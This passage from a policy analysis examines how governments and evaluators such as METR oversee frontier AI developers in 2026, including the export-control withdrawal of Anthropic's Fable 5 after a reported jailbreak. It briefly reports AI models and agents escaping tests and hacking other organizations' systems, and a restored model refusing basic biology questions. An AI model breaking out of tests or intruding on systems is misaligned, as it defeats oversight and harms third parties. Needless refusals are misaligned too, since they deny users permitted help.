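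Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance is meant to combine that expertise with public authority. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government could revoke the license of a private body that did its job badly. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later cofounded Anthropic. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and let licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

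Competition could also reward leniency, as Bullock warned about the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. Government oversight has to prevent this, so the commission needs enough expertise to recognize a bad certificate. It might need fewer experts than a full inspectorate, since it could recheck a random sample of certifications, as the Gujarat regulator did with smoke readings.

Revoking a license would also be a fairly credible threat. The developer would lose some legal protection but could keep its models running, so revocation would harm the public much less than a suspension would. The main weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

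### Whether having few developers makes dependence worse

Credit rating agencies show how private certifiers can come to depend on a few clients. The agencies earn their fees from the companies that issue the bonds they rate. They have thousands of clients for ordinary corporate bonds, so losing one costs them little, but a small group of banks arranged most of the mortgage-backed bond deals before 2008. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined a sample of 642 such deals and found that 12 arrangers accounted for about 80% of them.

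The economists Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan tested whether this affected the ratings by comparing mortgage bonds that had the same rating but came from large or small issuers. Among bonds sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers later lost more value. Investors had also demanded higher interest on them from the start, which suggests they suspected the ratings were generous. Large issuers may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that agencies were more lenient with the clients whose business mattered most to them.

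An AI auditor that depended on fees from four developers would be in a worse position than those agencies. METR has avoided this by refusing fees, but it still needs access to the same few companies to do its work. If one of the four excluded it, METR could no longer examine a quarter of the frontier, and no other company could replace the lost access.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges in the report that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected how it designed the process. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither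 solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have been necessary to get all four to take part, but it gives up one of the main benefits of inspecting several firms. METR had seen private information from four developers at the same time, so it was unusually well placed to say which had the weakest safeguards. A regulator could have used yardstick comparison to press the weakest company to catch up, which readers of the public report can't do.

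Other evidence suggests that the companies have not captured METR. In May 2026 it published a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report that argued the danger from automated research was very low. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote, citing problems including a lack of analytical rigor. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before, so the harsh public review did not end the relationship.

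One case can't show how the next company would respond, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety. But the case suggests a limit on developers' bargaining power. There are few credible evaluators as well as few developers, so a company that publicly ended its work with METR would have trouble finding a substitute that outsiders trusted. A right to withdraw silently, like the one in METR's pilot, removes this protection.

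For-profit assessors have an additional conflict. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company whose client might buy it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that client, much like patent examiners who hoped to work for the law firms whose applications they reviewed. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. OpenAI's terms call for assessors to disclose such conflicts.

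More developers would reduce this dependence but make close inspection much harder. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. At six people per company, they could cover four developers, with three people left for everything else. Forty developers would require 240 people. A concentrated industry therefore makes embedded inspection practical, but it also gives each inspector more to lose from offending a company.

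Legislators could reduce evaluators' dependence on AI developers without waiting for more developers to appear. Under European law, a company can dismiss its financial auditor only for proper reasons, which do not include a disagreement over accounting, and it must explain the dismissal to the authorities. A similar rule for AI would still let developers choose evaluators with the right expertise, but would stop them from ending an assessment because they disliked its findings.

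## Whether governments have been able to act against frontier AI companies

In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. The Federal Trade Commission, several states and the European Union also began to act against frontier developers, but they relied on slower legal powers that had produced few results by early December.

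### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models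 down because of a national security threat, but did not say what the threat was. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Its other models kept running.

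The department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely used the export control rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rules also let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

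Export law fits this use poorly. Customers send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers, but the model never leaves the servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, theoretical access to a technology also does not count as releasing it under the existing rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

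No court decided the question, because Anthropic complied and the dispute ended within three weeks. A lawsuit would have been difficult, since Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency actions. Willful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. The limits on court review and the criminal penalties help explain why Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, even though it considered the order a mistake.

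### Who lost access and what they could use instead

The model was three days old when the government recalled it, so few users could have come to depend on it, though Anthropic objected that it was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact on organizations to be limited. It named older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini as possible substitutes, but warned that people might have to take back some work that had depended on Fable 5's full abilities.

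The cost to Anthropic was probably modest too. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just after the shutdown, which suggests that few customers left for good. At that rate, losing all sales for 19 days would have cost about $3.5 billion. The true figure must be far lower, because most of its products stayed on sale and its revenue in June was probably smaller.

America's allies had less choice. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but when the British government asked for an exemption from the ban, the US government said there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that an American order could cut off their projects without warning (Martindale, 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*).

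The government stopped a developer's newest models but left the older ones running, which was in effect the narrow penalty that makes a threat credible. This is good evidence that a frontier developer is not too big to regulate when it releases a model. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year, and almost no evidence of whether officials would dare to shut down all of a developer's models at once.

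### Whether the danger justified the order

The two sides disagree about what Amazon found. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code to exploit one.

The published evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker from getting that code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained.

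But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. Officials may also have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead attackers to a larger one, since the model was the most capable ever released for finding and exploiting software flaws. That would have been a reason to test the safeguards urgently, but it is a weaker reason for a 90-minute deadline, especially if Anthropic is right that it had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

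Amazon's role is also hard to interpret. It is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, so a shutdown would hurt it financially, but it also develops its own models. The other callers have not been named, and some may be competitors. The calls clearly influenced the government, but they would amount to capture only if the order harmed the public. A company that finds a real security flaw ought to report it.

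### Why the government let the models return

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

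Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers found even the old safeguards that strong, the new filter can't fully explain the reversal. Rozenshtein points to another motive, the risk that a long ban would damage confidence in the American AI industry.

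The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, but the timing suggests that the ban gave officials a strong bargaining position. Customers were also affected, because the new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports users' complaints that the restored model performed worse and refused basic questions about biology.

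Mythos 5 returned four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense as security policy, since the government had vetted its users. It also shows that officials wanted American companies and agencies to have the model quickly. They were willing to withdraw it from everyone for two weeks, but perhaps not much longer.

### Power without a published standard

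The June order shows that the US government can act quickly against a frontier developer. There is also fairly strong evidence that it acted arbitrarily, since it had published no threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action, and its letter gave no details of the threat. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the decision came after the release and followed no formal tests.

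It is harder to establish that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company was already in court with the Defense Department, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic and that some people suspected retaliation. An administration official told Axios the reason was that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That could justify closer scrutiny of Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why officials acted on a finding that weaker models could apparently reproduce.

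By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had internet access because of an outside company's mistake, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The Commerce Department is not publicly known to have suspended any model over these break-ins, although they did more demonstrated harm than Amazon's jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the break-ins happened in tests, so withdrawing a product from customers might not have prevented them. The difference in treatment is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of favoritism.

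A shared scale for judging jailbreaks would make such decisions less arbitrary. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on new ability. But developers have an interest in a formula that makes their own failures look minor, so officials could adopt the criteria and set the threshold for government action themselves.

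### Licensing without a licensing law

On June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the limited release as a response to pressure from the administration. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) says the restriction was temporary. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

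This time OpenAI accepted the restriction without a government order, though Sam Altman called it "bad news" and the company lost about two weeks of wider sales. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best models within hours. A person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies would now avoid antagonizing the White House.

The technology policy analyst Adam Conner argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, even though the president's executive order of June 2 said that it created no licensing requirement. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he writes that if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests, a program is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but an administration official supported its argument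 by telling Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government.

An essay in Just Security on the executive order predicted that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless Congress had authorized it. That may be right, but a court can rule only if someone sues. A developer has much less to lose by waiting two weeks than by fighting the government that controls its exports and buys its products, so an informal system can last even if its legal basis is weak.

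By early August the administration had written a framework for reviewing models before release but declined to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Several officials, rather than a single office, share the job of reviewing models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments, a question that matters to Britain's AI Security Institute.

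### Whether secret rules invite favoritism

Only the participating companies could see the rules. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. A smaller developer approaching the frontier may therefore have to design its tests and plan its release without knowing the rules that its largest competitors can see. Nolan reports that smaller labs are unhappy about this.

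Secrecy also makes unequal treatment difficult to prove. If officials approve one company's model in five days and another's in 30, the second company can't argue that they misapplied a rule when the rule doesn't specify what they should look for. Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but under the present system it could happen without outsiders finding out.

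The framework's exclusion of open models shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has changed a policy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports the exclusion. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before, and that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings on the framework. The exclusion is hard to defend as safety policy, because checking a model before release is especially valuable when nobody can recall it afterward. But the administration had supported open models for over a year, partly to compete with China. Huang may have changed the framework, or he may have lobbied for something officials already wanted.

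Semafor offers a less sinister explanation for the secrecy. It argues that the government has little to hide because it has not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. If so, the rules are more likely to reflect confusion than corruption. They could still favor large companies, because officials with no fixed standard have to rely on people they know and trust.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the government's cyber tests would help developers train models to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the trigger for a review, whether a published number or a classified test, should be only a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for changes made after training. The government could keep those tests secret and still publish which office decides, how long it may take and how a company can appeal.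 A list of past decisions, with dates, would let outsiders check whether some companies wait longer than others.

### Slower action by the FTC, the states and the EU

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a consumer protection investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. More often it gets an order that binds the company for up to 20 years, with possible fines for breaking it. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

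The subpoenas are good evidence that the government can demand information that developers would not give an outside evaluator. The FTC doesn't need Anthropic's consent to read its internal messages. However, consumer law applies when a company has misled or unfairly harmed its customers, and a company with a dangerous model may have done neither until the model causes a disaster.

State attorneys general have gone further and sued. Florida filed a case against OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. Cases like these can take years.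 Mississippi brought the first state lawsuit against the tobacco industry in 1994, and most states settled in 1998.

Because several states can sue independently, a developer can't stop all the lawsuits by winning over one official. Most states also have less to lose than the federal government, since they don't host a frontier developer or depend on one for national defense. But their cases concern harm to individual users, which produces victims and evidence, and there is no similar group of plaintiffs for a catastrophe that has not happened.

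The European Commission got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can restrict or recall a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

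A central legal dispute may be whether the AI Act covers those tests. The law exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies here. If they are right, Europe's regulator could have ample power over products but very little over this earlier stage, when some of the worst risks arise.

A fine is also a more credible threat than a ban for the Commission, because it would leave the model available. Europeans rely heavily on American models, and in June they experienced losing one. Banning a leading model would impose the same loss on them and would probably provoke Washington as well.

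| Action | Legal power | Speed | Result by December 5 | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | Controls lifted on June 30 | Up to 19 days of lost sales, a stricter filter and new commitments to the government |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None cited | Agreed before the launch | Broad launch approved by July 8 | About two weeks of wider sales |
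| FTC investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Months | Pending | Legal costs and possible changes to models |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection law | Probably years | Pending | Legal costs, possible penalties and changes to ChatGPT |
| EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | AI Act | Four months from the start of the powers to the reported plan | Not yet formally open | Possible fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

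The fastest government actions had the weakest legal basis and the fewest safeguards against abuse. The slower ones give companies a chance to defend themselves, but none could have stopped a dangerous model on the day someone discovered the problem. The lack of a fast option with a solid legal basis and safeguards is the best argument for emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act.

### How much the government depends on a few suppliers

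Governments are customers of these companies as well as their regulators. In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered its chatbot to American federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency for an initial period. These prices save taxpayers money at first, but they encourage agencies to build their work around products that may later be expensive to replace.

The military's dispute with Anthropic shows both the government's dependence on a frontier AI company and the limits of that dependence. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company's terms barred using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary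 for research and engineering, argued publicly that the military could come to rely on a company's models and then be unable to use them in an emergency.

When Anthropic refused to change its terms, the Defense Department threatened both to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act and to label it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was essential to national security and the second implied it was a danger. In late February the department chose the label, which was meant to keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase them out.

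A government wholly dependent on Anthropic would not have started this dispute. Within about a day, OpenAI had signed its own agreement to provide AI for classified work. That gave the department another supplier on paper, but the six-month transition better indicates how long it expected to need Claude. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The label threatened to cost Anthropic much more by driving away defense contractors.

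Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand while that case continued. Rozenshtein, writing in June, called the designation legally dubious. By then the same administration was treating Mythos as powerful enough to need export controls, and government agencies were among the first users to regain access to it. Some officials considered Anthropic an unacceptable supplier, but others apparently found its model too useful to give up.

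The department punished Anthropic for limiting what the government could do, not for breaking a rule that protects the public. The penalty shows that a frontier developer can't count on its importance to shield it from the state. It also shows other developers that they can lose government business over safety restrictions. Having several suppliers made the penalty more credible, regardless of whether the government's demand was wise.

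### The argument over a federal backstop

Even if a government can do without any one developer, it might still have to worry about the money invested in the whole industry. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure. After an outcry, she said the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one from the government for its commitments.

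Sacks, then still in the White House, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The United States had at least five major frontier companies, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Like rescues, tax credits and loan guarantees can shift part of the cost of a bad investment to the public.

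Sacks's reason for ruling out a bailout, that four other companies would remain if one failed, is more convincing than his promise. Governments have often promised not to rescue banks and then rescued them, and a social media post cannot bind a later administration. The other four companies would still matter in a crisis, but they would be less help to the lenders and builders who had financed data centers for the failed company, particularly if those rivals were cutting their spending too.

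The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the spending goes on imports, which don't count toward American output. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%, or somewhat under $200 billion a year. For comparison, US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

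These estimates suggest that a sharp fall in AI investment would hurt the economy but would not by itself cause a crisis on that scale. However, they cover only the boom, and a crash that bankrupted heavily indebted lenders could harm the economy more than the boom helped it. Even then, the government would have little reason to save a particular AI developer. It could cut interest rates or support the lenders, as it would after any other crash, and let the developer's shareholders lose their money.

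### Rescuing a company or keeping its models running

A failing AI company's models can be kept running without rescuing the company, which would mean protecting some of its shareholders or creditors from losses. Whoever runs the models needs only the legal right to use them, enough computing power, and staff who can operate them and maintain their safeguards. American bankruptcy law allows a company to keep serving customers while a court decides what its creditors get. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their own cloud services, so they have experience running it for customers.

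The cost of keeping the service running would depend on who needed it. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 goes to answering users' questions (roughly the share that did not go to research and training in 2025), six months of full service would cost about $12.5 billion, and customers' payments would cover part of that. The government could pay far less if it supported only hospitals, the military and other essential users until they changed suppliers. It would not have to pay for training the next model, which accounts for much of a frontier developer's spending.

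The evidence from 2026 suggests that a government would need continuity of service. In February, the Defense Department asked for time to stop using Anthropic and did not try to preserve the company. In June, most customers could switch to another model. Neither case involved a bankruptcy, but both concerned the loss of a model, and the main difficulty was the time users needed to switch.

Keeping an old model running is only a short-term solution, because attackers would keep looking for new jailbreaks and a bankrupt company might lose the engineers who knew how to fix them. A government contract could require the developer to deposit a working copy of the model and its safeguards with a trusted operator, but each additional copy could be stolen. For most agencies, a tested arrangement with a second supplier would be safer. The military may need both a deposited copy and a second supplier,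 because fewer companies can supply classified systems.

### Decisions that leave no record

All of these actions happened within about ten months, and the FTC, state and European cases are still unresolved. A large settlement or a court defeat could change the assessment of any of them. The June withdrawal is the only known case in which a government shut down a frontier model already on sale. Senior officials openly disliked the company involved, so the case can't show whether they would have moved as fast against a developer with closer ties to the White House.

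Nobody can count the times a government considered acting and decided not to. Anthropic says it told officials about Fable 5 several times before June 9 and that they didn't object. The public knows about that decision only because of the dispute that followed. If a regulator finds a serious flaw in a model but keeps quiet because too many agencies use it, there may be no subpoena, letter or lawsuit to study. An inspector general could look for such cases by comparing the warnings officials received with the actions they took, but only if officials had to record their reasons for doing nothing.
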